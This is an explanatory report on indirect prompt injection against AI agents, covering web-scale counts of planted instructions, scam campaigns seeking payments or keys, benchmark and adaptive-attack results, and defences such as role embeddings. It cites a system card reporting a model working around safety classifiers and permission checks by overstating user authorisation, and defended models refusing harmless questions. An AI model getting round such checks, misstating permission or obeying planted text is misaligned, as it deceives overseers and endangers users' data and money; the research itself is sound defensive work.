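A user's approval is a weak safeguard even when it is genuine. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and it warns that people stop paying close attention after many of them. Its alternative, auto mode, has a second model decide whether the user authorised each action that could do real damage, so both the agent and the model that checks it need to identify what the user said. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use this mode from 14 August 2026.

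The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own writing or the results of its tools. A line on a web page that poses as the user might fool the agent, but the checking model would not see it among the user's messages. An approval that the agent wrote itself should also be missing from those messages, provided the software stored it as the agent's text. If Dwyer's first suspicion was right and the software stored it as a user message, the checking model would treat it as real consent.

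An attacker can also exploit delegation. An agent often hands part of its work to a subagent, a second copy with its own conversation. In Claude Code, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message in that conversation. If a web page has hijacked the main agent, the attacker's order can reach the subagent under a real user tag, and even a subagent that tracked roles perfectly would treat it as authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while it can still compare that task with what the human asked for.

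A model can also misstate the user's permission without confusing any roles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. While monitoring use inside the company, Anthropic also found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with very rare ones in which subagents were launched with their permission checks turned off, made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The company says that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

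## How common are web pages that carry such instructions?

Security researchers staged the thefts from Copilot, Antigravity and Cowork, so those cases don't show how often anyone plants instructions for agents on the open web. Several groups tried to measure this in 2026, most of them by searching Common Crawl, a public archive for which a nonprofit collects two to three billion web pages at a time. They found thousands of pages with instructions for AI, but most of these were jokes, protests or attempts to keep AI away. Very few were requests for passwords or keys.

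### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a single server name, roughly equivalent to one website.

The researchers searched for known phrases because running an AI classifier on that many pages would have cost too much. They took phrases from research papers, industry reports and published attacks, then added variants with synonyms, for a total of 3,963. The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers judged similar matches as a group and the rest one at a time. They kept those that functioned as instructions to an AI system.

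The researchers accepted all matches in HTTP headers as genuine without having the reviewers check them, because such a phrase has no ordinary use in a header. HTTP headers are technical lines that a web server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display.

That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The number of hosts is usually a better guide to how many people do this, since a site owner can put the same line on every page.

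Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. They searched only for matching pages, so the extra cases can't show how common injections are, but they do add evidence about what instructions injections contain. The combined collection has 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. About half of those hosts carried the same stock text, and such copying can easily inflate a count.

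Many of the injections had been online for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

The number of malicious injections also seems to be growing. Google searched several versions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 (*AI threats in the wild*, 2026). Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or a few thousand.

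### Who puts them there

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, and more than half of these were in headers. Another 18% came from people who post material on someone else's platform, such as employers advertising jobs. Comments by ordinary users were only 2% of the total, but they appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts. An attacker therefore doesn't need to own a website, and an agent can't safely treat everything on a respectable site as its owner's words.

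Most of the injections were copies. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 covered 95% of the cases. The security company Forcepoint noticed similar repetition among the injections it found and thought this suggested "organized tooling", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Repetition can also come from people copying jokes from each other. The most common template in Khodayari and colleagues' larger study, with 3,504 uses, is just a request to the model for random numbers, and they say their data don't show coordination.

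*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a newer scan, looked only at headers. It examined 217,097,223 responses from web servers, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 collection. In these, 7,959 sites sent a header meant for AI, almost all of them only to tell agents where to find something, such as a file describing the site. Thirty sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. The low count is more convincing because Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for agents and so has a reason to play up the threat.

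Searches of files written for language models also found few prompt injections. Many sites now publish a file called llms.txt, which gives AI systems a short guide to the site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 such files and reports prompt injections in only "a few". Signals Corps found injection attempts in the files of two out of 113,457 sites.

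### What the injections ask for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections by aim. The table lists the main groups in the combined collection, roughly from mild to severe. One injection can have more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Make the model produce nonsense or endless text | 8,469 | 1,840 |
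| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a command, usually a destructive one | 157 | 24 |
| Extract private data | 13 | 10 |

The first two groups mostly come from people who don't want AI on their site, or at least want to know when it is there. Some job advertisements, for instance, contain an instruction for any AI that drafts an application to include a telltale phrase. The requests for nonsense are often a cruder version of the same protest, because they spoil the data that programs collect from the site.

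Promotional injections are less innocent because they mislead the person using the AI. Most are instructions to praise a product or business, review it positively, or cite the page as the best source on its subject. In 48 cases, a job candidate wanted a screening system to rate them highly.

The destructive commands would do serious damage if an agent with enough access ran them, but the people who wrote them may not expect that to happen. Google also found pages that tried to delete a reader's files. It judged them unlikely to succeed and mostly attributed them to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

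### Pages that want money

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, took a more alarming view in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). It described injections as "being actively weaponized" and rated their severity by the harm they would do if they worked, so a joke command to delete a database counts as critical, however unlikely an agent is to obey it.

Of the injections Unit 42 detected, 28.6% asked for irrelevant output, 14.2% tried to destroy data, 9.5% tried to get harmful content past an AI moderator and 6.2% sought an unauthorised payment. The report doesn't give the number of pages searched or the number of injections found, so we can't tell from these shares how common any of the attacks are. The report recommends products from Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, as protection.

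Unit 42's individual cases are more useful. One was a scam ad for "military glasses" with hidden instructions telling an AI ad checker to approve it. The scammer tried 24 versions of the instructions on a single page, which suggests a serious attempt to make money. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker. Four of its twelve published cases tried to get money from an AI agent's user, through a subscription, a donation, a purchase of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer.

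*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by Zscaler, another security company, describes two campaigns in more detail. In the first, a site posed as the documentation for a Python software library and appeared in search results for it. Hidden text told agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the site accepted payment by card or in the cryptocurrency Ether. Zscaler found ten code repositories from the same source, each linked to a similar site.

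The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the amount this site asked for. Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier attacks, so they are not evidence that an agent paid for the fake licence.

The second campaign used a fake site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site contained instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the official one. A person who followed that recommendation could end up on the fraudulent site even if the agent had only answered a question.

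Zscaler then tested both sites on 26 models. Four of them paid for the licence when run in an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, though no real money was involved. Two models mistook the fake DeBank site for the real one in some conditions, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the official site. These results show that a scam already on the web can work on some models. Zscaler overstates them when it says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", because the tests ran in a sandbox.

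Zscaler doesn't say how many pages it searched either. One of its ten linked sites is the shoe shop from Unit 42's list, so the two reports partly describe the same operation. Adding up their cases would count it twice.

### What happened when models read them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had collected worked. They picked 100 distinct injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML source code, the complete server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. This made 5,200 attempts, and the researchers read every reply.

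The models followed the injection in 81 attempts, or 1.6%. The smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed it in 4.2% of attempts, and the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, in 0.6%.

Models also followed injections more often in plain text (3.9%) than in HTML or snapshots (1.1%) or complete server responses (0.2%). Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the longer forms keep clues that a line was hidden from human readers, while plain text makes it look like part of the article. Many fetching tools pass only a page's words to the agent, which would remove those clues. But some of the difference comes from errors rather than resistance. About a quarter of the attempts with complete responses ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model.

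In six cases, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These results apply only to summaries. The models had no files to read and no way to send anything, so the test can't show how often an agent would upload a secrets file. Most of the injections were also crude, and a low success rate for jokes and protests is weak evidence that a carefully prepared attack would fail.

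Andrews ran a small test of three Claude models in real agent software, Claude Code. The models noticed instructions in the test headers but did not act on them by default. They complied in seven of nine runs where the prompt asked them to do as the site said. The user had given the site some authority in those runs, so the models could comply without mistaking the site's text for the user's.

### Requests for secrets and fake user messages

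Only 4 of the 15,387 injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were requests for secrets such as access keys, each on a page from a different host. The other nine attempts to extract data were for the system prompt. The study has no separate count of requests for files.

The other reports give a few examples but no usable total. Google found "a small number" of attempts to steal data, and the one it shows is a site owner's experiment. Unit 42's published example is a request for a company's contact details. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which summarizes Forcepoint's findings, lists theft of access keys among the aims of ten injections found on live websites. So requests like the one in the programmer's case are rare in the published searches, although at least a few people have tried something similar.

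None of the studies reports how many injections imitated a message from the user. Khodayari and colleagues labelled eight persuasion techniques, including claims of authority and requests to play a role, but not posing as the user. More than 1,200 of the injections in their study openly addressed any AI that might be reading, which makes it fairly obvious that the text comes from the website, not the user.

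In the closest examples, attackers imitate a source with more authority than the user. OffSeq's summary mentions fake system prompt tags, and Unit 42 describes a page with a marker that seemed to open an administrator's session. These are attempts at role spoofing, but they don't show that attackers have begun using fake user labels.

The search method may also partly explain why the results contain no fake user messages. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found told the model to abandon its current task, but many of their search phrases were commands of that kind. An ordinary-sounding request beneath a user label might contain none of the 3,963 search phrases. They could not simply have searched for the label either, because it is also common in chat transcripts and help pages.

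### What the counts miss

Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. Their search covered explicit text, so it could miss instructions inside images, in other languages or in unfamiliar wording. The Zscaler licence scam shows another gap, since it presented the payment as a routine step in the agent's work. The larger study has no category for payments.

Public archives also leave out many of the places where a targeted attack would appear. Common Crawl doesn't collect private emails or pages behind a login, and it has little from the large social networks. Someone who wants one company's passwords has little reason to put instructions on a public page. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot, for example, used a single email to an employee, which no scan of the web would have found.

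A website can also show different text to different visitors. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. The archive may therefore contain some text that sites show to AI bots in general, but it would not include instructions that a site shows only to one company's agent.

The pages in the largest count date from October 2025, and those in Google's search from February 2026 at the latest. Criminals' interest in indirect prompt injection may also have grown since then. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that they are developing tools for attacking agents with it.

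The counts exaggerate the danger in another respect, because they include every attempt, even on pages that no agent has ever opened. Khodayari and colleagues found injections less often on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones. If an agent does open a page with an injection, it may have no payment tool or access to files, in which case the instruction can do little more than spoil a summary. Measuring actual harm would require records of what agents read and did afterwards. The companies that run the agents may have such records, but a web archive does not.

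## How well do current agents resist?

Researchers test directly whether an agent that opens a page with planted instructions will obey them, and their results can differ widely even for one model. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares seven models on AgentDojo and a second benchmark. In its AgentDojo tests, attacks with a fixed goal succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.7% of first attempts. When Edelman and colleagues used imitation user messages in the same environment, the same model carried out 29.7% of the attacker's tasks.

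Some of the gap comes from the setup, because Edelman and colleagues inserted their text unescaped. But they also built their attack around a weakness they suspected, and published scores depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. A fixed test reuses known attacks, which makes it easy to repeat and convenient for comparing models, but developers may have trained their models on the same or similar attacks. An adaptive attacker targets one defence and revises the attack until it succeeds.

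Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that we learn little about how vulnerable a system is from weak attacks. Google therefore optimises its test attacks to be as strong as possible. It then tries each one on many conversations, since a real attacker wouldn't know what the user and the model had been discussing.

### Twelve defences against attackers who revise

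Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how misleading fixed tests can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against injections or jailbreaks. The original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

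In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes some text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to decide what to try next. The researchers gave the programs a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence would hold, not how much computing power it would take to break. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

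Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside material so that the model can distinguish it from trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Of four separate filters that look for injections, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

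The StruQ result is the most relevant to roles, because StruQ trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. The attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase instead of answering, and this worked in every case the researchers tried. Against the defences that rely on training, their program mostly imitated system-level instructions, which is also role spoofing, but of the developer rather than the user.

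On a selected group of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the contest participants succeeded every time. The last figure is for the participants as a group, so one person working alone might not have matched it.

These rates don't measure the chance that a web page will hijack a real agent. The programs learned from the defended system's reactions, including the filters' confidence scores, but someone who plants a line in a web page usually can't see how a stranger's agent reacts to it. Still, hiding how the defence worked gave only modest protection to MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its tool calls. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked and 95% when the attacker knew everything.

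Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, who presumably include most of the people whose jokes and protests appear in web archives.

### Results for recent models

Developers now train their own adaptive attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models scored too high on the usual robustness tests for the scores to show further progress. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing.

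According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's indirect tests. Two related models, Terra and Luna, failed 3.32% and 2.94% of the time. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust, so the low failure rate on its direct attacks may partly reflect training against it.

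Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for a newer model. They work out to a failure rate of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect attacks, the kind the programmer's agent faces.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic breaks down attack success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in one setting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

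Newer Claude models have done much better in at least some settings. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest rate so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but judged the model's overall resistance to attacks on agents to be about the same as its predecessors'.

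Tests by outsiders show weaker resistance, although they mostly cover older models. Dziemian (2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once on each of the 13 leading models tested. Gray Swan designed the contest with the British and American government institutes for AI testing and several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

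*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests agents on tasks that include legal filings and confidential correspondence. It ran some models both in their developer's own agent software and in another agent program, OpenClaw. Switching software changed the rates by at most a few points, while switching models changed them by about 50 points. The table shows its results beside the developers' own results.

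| Source of the figures | Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks, average | 3.77% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 attempts, added safeguards | 57.1% |
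| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| DTap, May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Indirect attacks, two kinds of software | 58.1% and 59.1% |
| DTap, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Indirect attacks, two kinds of software | 9.5% and 12.5% |

The rows can't be read as a ranking, because the tasks, the attackers and the number of attempts all differ. Even within one test, a low rate can be misleading. In DTap, gpt-oss-120b had a rate of 30.9%, about half that of GPT-5.2, despite weaker safety training. The researchers explain that gpt-oss-120b could take in less text and so missed some of the planted instructions.

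*On Task, Off Track* avoids this problem by counting only cases in which the agent reached the planted text. It tested attacks with a fixed goal and also attacks with a goal close to the user's task, which were meant to make the agent produce a wrong or harmful result. The table shows success rates on AgentDojo at the first attempt and within three attempts.

| Model | Fixed goal | Near the user's task, wrong result | Near the user's task, harmful result |
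|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% / 2.3% | 13.7% / 32.4% | 2.1% / 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% / 1.5% | 5.4% / 10.9% | 2.1% / 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% / 1.5% | 3.4% / 7.5% | 1.4% / 2.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% / 1.5% | 6.2% / 16.4% | 3.5% / 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% / 5.9% | 16.4% / 32.2% | 4.2% / 8.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost immune to attacks with the fixed goal, but when the goal was close to the user's task, about a third of the attacks caused a wrong result within three attempts.

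### How a small rate grows with repetition

An attacker who wants a secrets file needs to succeed only once, so the rate for a single attempt understates the danger. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) therefore reports Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

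P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, 24 attempts would be enough for a 50% chance.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. Suppose one agent in 100 always obeys a certain page and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but showing the page to the 99 repeatedly achieves nothing. Similar attempts tend to fail together, so the formula overstates the risk. It can also understate it, because an attacker who learns from failures will do better on later attempts.

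Anthropic's February figures show how large the difference can be. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the actual rate was 78.6%, which eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. The formula can work quite well over a few attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol and wrong results, it predicts 35.7% within three attempts, and the measured rate was 32.4%.

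In the Anthropic evaluation that Willison discussed in August, none of 720 attacks succeeded. This is a very good result, but if the attacks were independent, a true success rate as high as 0.4% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. A new kind of attack could also have a different success rate from the attacks tested.

### Recognising an attack or recognising its source

The programmer's agent might ignore the attacker's line because it looks like an attempt to steal passwords, or because it came from a web page and the programmer never asked for it. Either way, the agent would write the same summary, and a test would record a failed attack.

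With less familiar requests, an agent that only recognises attacks may carry out a harmless-sounding request from a web page, and may refuse a user's legitimate request because it resembles an attack. An agent that tracks who sent each request would avoid both mistakes. Edelman and colleagues found most models nearly defenceless when the same request could be legitimate or an attack depending on who sent it, which suggests that current models rely a good deal on recognising attacks.

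*On Task, Off Track* similarly reports that, for all seven models, attacks closely related to the user's task succeeded more often on AgentDojo when they aimed at a wrong result than at a harmful one. If the models had disregarded instructions from tools, how harmful the goal was should have made less difference. In DTap, attacks that tried to get harmful messages or discriminatory profiles also succeeded less often than one that changed the recipient of an email, which succeeded up to 88.2% of the time.

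Neither result proves that the models mistook the source of the text. An agent has to rely on what its tools return, so text closely related to the user's task can mislead it with false information rather than a false command. If a web page gives the wrong date for a meeting, an agent that knows the date came from the page may still put it in the calendar.

*Bad Memory* (2026) tested agents by planting instructions in the files they keep as memory between sessions. Two of its results suggest that how an agent handles an injection doesn't depend only on whether it recognises it. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed a planted rule that promoted a brand, described it as shaped like a prompt injection and refused to follow it. But it left the user to decide whether to delete the rule, so the rule was still there in later sessions. GPT-5.2 never carried out a planted command to use a tool without authorisation,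 but it didn't identify the text as malicious and moved it to another file.

The 0% attack success rate against GPT-5.2 would count as perfect resistance on a leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether the model treated the text as having no authority or failed to act on it for some unrelated reason.

### Defences that react to surface features

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested defended models on prompts that contained no attack. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in each prompt and counted how often the model refused each question. They used Llama 3 and Mistral, two families of open models, each with no defence, with StruQ, and with SecAlign, a related training method. The table shows the results for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

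| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models mostly answered the first question and often refused the second, though both were harmless. Li and colleagues explain that attacks in the training data often appear late in the prompt, so a model can do well in training by rejecting whatever comes late. This shortcut also works on fixed tests, which tend to put the attack in the same place. But the position of text has little to do with who wrote it, so a model that relies on position may answer only one of a user's two requests.

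The evidence for a second shortcut, distrust of certain words, is weaker than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues write that a single word common in attacks raises refusals by 40 to 50 points in both trained models and external filters. Their results show increases of that size for only two of the five filters, ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard. In the trained models, the change ranged from a 3-point fall to a 12-point rise.

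Even for those two filters, the comparison uses different sets of harmless prompts, which may differ in more than the suspicious words. When the researchers removed only those words, ProtectAIv2's refusal rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, so the words caused more than half of its refusals. LakeraGuard's rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so most of its refusals must have had another cause.

Li and colleagues also report that defended models lose accuracy on subjects missing from the defence's training data. For Llama 3 with StruQ, this loss looks largely like the position effect again. The defence lowered the model's MMLU accuracy from 68% to 60% on first questions, but from 62% to 5% on second questions.

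Filters involve a similar trade-off between missing attacks and refusing innocent text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) explains that filters based on fixed patterns miss attacks that are worded in new ways, while trained classifiers catch more of these attacks but also flag ordinary questions about prompt injection. Such a classifier could flag a programmer's request to summarise an article on the subject.

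The experiments by Li and colleagues show that a model can reject most attacks on a standard test without having learned to tell an attacker's instruction from a legitimate one. They cover two older model families and two training methods, so they can't show whether Claude or GPT-6 uses the same shortcuts.

### Falling rates and role perception

Attack success rates have fallen in several tests that use adaptive attacks, and those declines are more convincing than low success rates for fixed attacks. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Google had trained the newer model on a large set of automatically generated injections to teach it to ignore the planted instruction and continue with the user's request. Attacks take more effort when they succeed less often, and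 some attackers will give up.

Training on injections could lower the attack success rate by teaching a model to notice that an instruction came from a tool, or by teaching it what injections usually look like. The rate alone doesn't show which the model learned. When Edelman and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about who sent a message, it learned to handle one kind of misleading cue perfectly but still had no defense against another.

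Edelman and colleagues used a better measure, a ratio that compares how often an agent follows injected requests with how often it follows the user's own. If role perception improves, this ratio should fall even for requests that look harmless. Progress on this measure has not been steady, since Claude Opus 5 did much worse than the older Claude Opus 4.8 in their AgentDojo tests.

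## Can a model be built or trained to keep track of roles?

If an agent reliably represented the attacker's line as text from a web page, posing as the user would not help the attacker. Developers have tried to do this by training models on conflicts between roles, marking outside text more clearly, and changing models so that every token carries its role. Edelman and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and monitoring it for mistakes about roles.

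### Training on conflicting instructions

In 2024, OpenAI taught models the instruction hierarchy with examples in which they had to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher-ranked ones and ignore the rest. OpenAI could not share this training set, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built their own version for *Instructional Segment Embedding*. They had GPT-4o split 10,000 ordinary prompts into system instructions, user instructions and data, and then added attacks for the model being trained to ignore.

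SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to each poisoned input, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second. This worked very well against known attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always got past Meta's version.

Ye and colleagues saw a similar gap in their agent tests. When a web page contained only a standard injection, a hidden fake user command, most of the models uploaded the secrets file in no more than 2% of attempts, although gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning, every model uploaded the file in 56% to 70% of attempts. Presumably the models' training had included many fake commands but few examples of forged reasoning.

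A much smaller change in the attack can be enough to weaken a model's resistance. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on one set of attacks, all placed at the end of the data, became much less robust when attack text also appeared at the beginning. Similarly, in the fine-tuning experiment by Edelman and colleagues, resistance to misleading wording hardly carried over to misleading formatting.

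### The cost of suspicion

Ye and colleagues concede that continually adding new attacks to the training data works up to a point, but they argue that it has a drawback even when it works. Suppose developers train an agent to resist requests to upload a secrets file. If the agent can't distinguish the programmer's request from a web page's, it will also resist the programmer, who may have a good reason to copy the file to a new server. Whether the upload happens then depends on whether the model classifies it as allowed, not on who asked.

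They make the same argument about forged reasoning. A model that learns to distrust text that sounds like reasoning has to distrust its own reasoning too. It must spend effort checking that reasoning, and because it no longer acts on it unconditionally, people can learn less about its behaviour by reading it.

Attack success rates have nonetheless fallen a great deal. In coding tests from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, 7.03% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, both without added safeguards. The card doesn't describe the training that produced this improvement, but it gives little sign that the model became less useful, since both models completed 99.82% of a set of legitimate cybersecurity tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the injections slightly better than Opus 5 but completed only 91.55% of the tasks. This may reflect the trade-off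 that Ye and colleagues describe, or Sonnet 5 may just be more cautious.

Cybersecurity tasks differ from uploads, however, and the results of the AgentDojo tests by Edelman and colleagues look less favourable. Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer of the attacker's tasks than GPT-5.4 did, but also fewer when the real user asked for them. Some of the tasks were openly malicious, so this difference is not simply a loss of usefulness. But as Ye and colleagues' argument predicts, Opus 5's lower injection rate came from doing fewer of these tasks for anyone, not from recognising who had asked.

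Suspicion of instructions in a text can also make a model worse at working on that text. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, a 2026 test of defended models, distinguishes between executing an instruction, ignoring it and processing it as data. For example, it inserts a question into a document and asks the model to translate the document. The model fails if it obeys the document by answering the question, but it also fails if it leaves the question out of the translation, which a test that counted only successful attacks would record as a good defence. It should translate the question like any other sentence, which requires recognising the question as data without treating it as a threat.

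### Marking outside text

Role tags appear only at the edges of a message, so few tokens carry the signal. Wu and colleagues worried that it would fade in a long input, such as a novel the user wants summarised. Li and colleagues later measured traces of the tags in Qwen3.8-27B and found that they did fade in this way for user and system messages.

Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, marks outside text throughout, for instance by putting an unusual character between the words, and tells the model that text marked this way is only data. It needs no training and works with any model. StruQ, from the same year, puts markers only at the edges of the text and reserves special tokens for them. It removes anything resembling these tokens from the data and trains the model to follow only the instruction part of the input.

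Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated both almost every time. A mark can indicate where text came from, but the model may still give more weight to how the text sounds.

Marks are also useless if an attacker can produce genuine ones. Many tokenizers can be set to read typed markers as ordinary text, but Zhan and colleagues point out that this standard fix covers only tokens that the model's makers have declared special, so other reserved markers may still be read as genuine. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) proposes changing the tokenizer to remove the reserved number from forged markers while keeping all the text. It also tested an instruction to treat the user's message as data, and the effect varied a lot between models. Where the instruction stopped a plain injection but not a forged turn, removing the reserved number stopped the forged turn.

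This fixes a vulnerability in open models, but it doesn't stop a bare "User:" or the imitations in Edelman and colleagues' tests, which contained no genuine special tokens.

### A role signal in every token

Before the first layer, a model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called its embedding. The word "send" has the same embedding in a user's request and in a web page, so the model has to work out the difference from the surrounding text. Wu and colleagues proposed adding a second list of numbers that depends only on the role:

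e_m = E_token(x_m) + E_role(h_m)

Here x_m is the token at position m, and h_m is 0 for system text, 1 for user text, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. The software sets h_m, so nothing an attacker types can change it. The model learns the four role vectors during instruction tuning. In 2024, Wu and colleagues reported that this method improved average resistance by up to 15.75 percentage points on one set of attacks and 18.68 on another, without making the models less capable.

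Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, replaced the addition with a rotation. Instructions keep their usual embeddings. For data, the model takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation is fixed and adds no trainable parameters. The researchers applied it to six models that had no instruction or safety tuning and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, none of which contained an attack. For comparison, they trained two other versions of each model, one with Wu and colleagues' role vectors and an ordinary one with special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which.

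One of their tests plants an instruction at the end of the data telling the model to print a particular word. The table shows how often the model did so.

| Model | Ordinary | Added role vectors | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 45.7% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.3% | 44.2% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.3% | 54.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.0% | 40.4% | 8.1% |
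| Mistral 7B | 33.4% | 50.4% | 9.6% |

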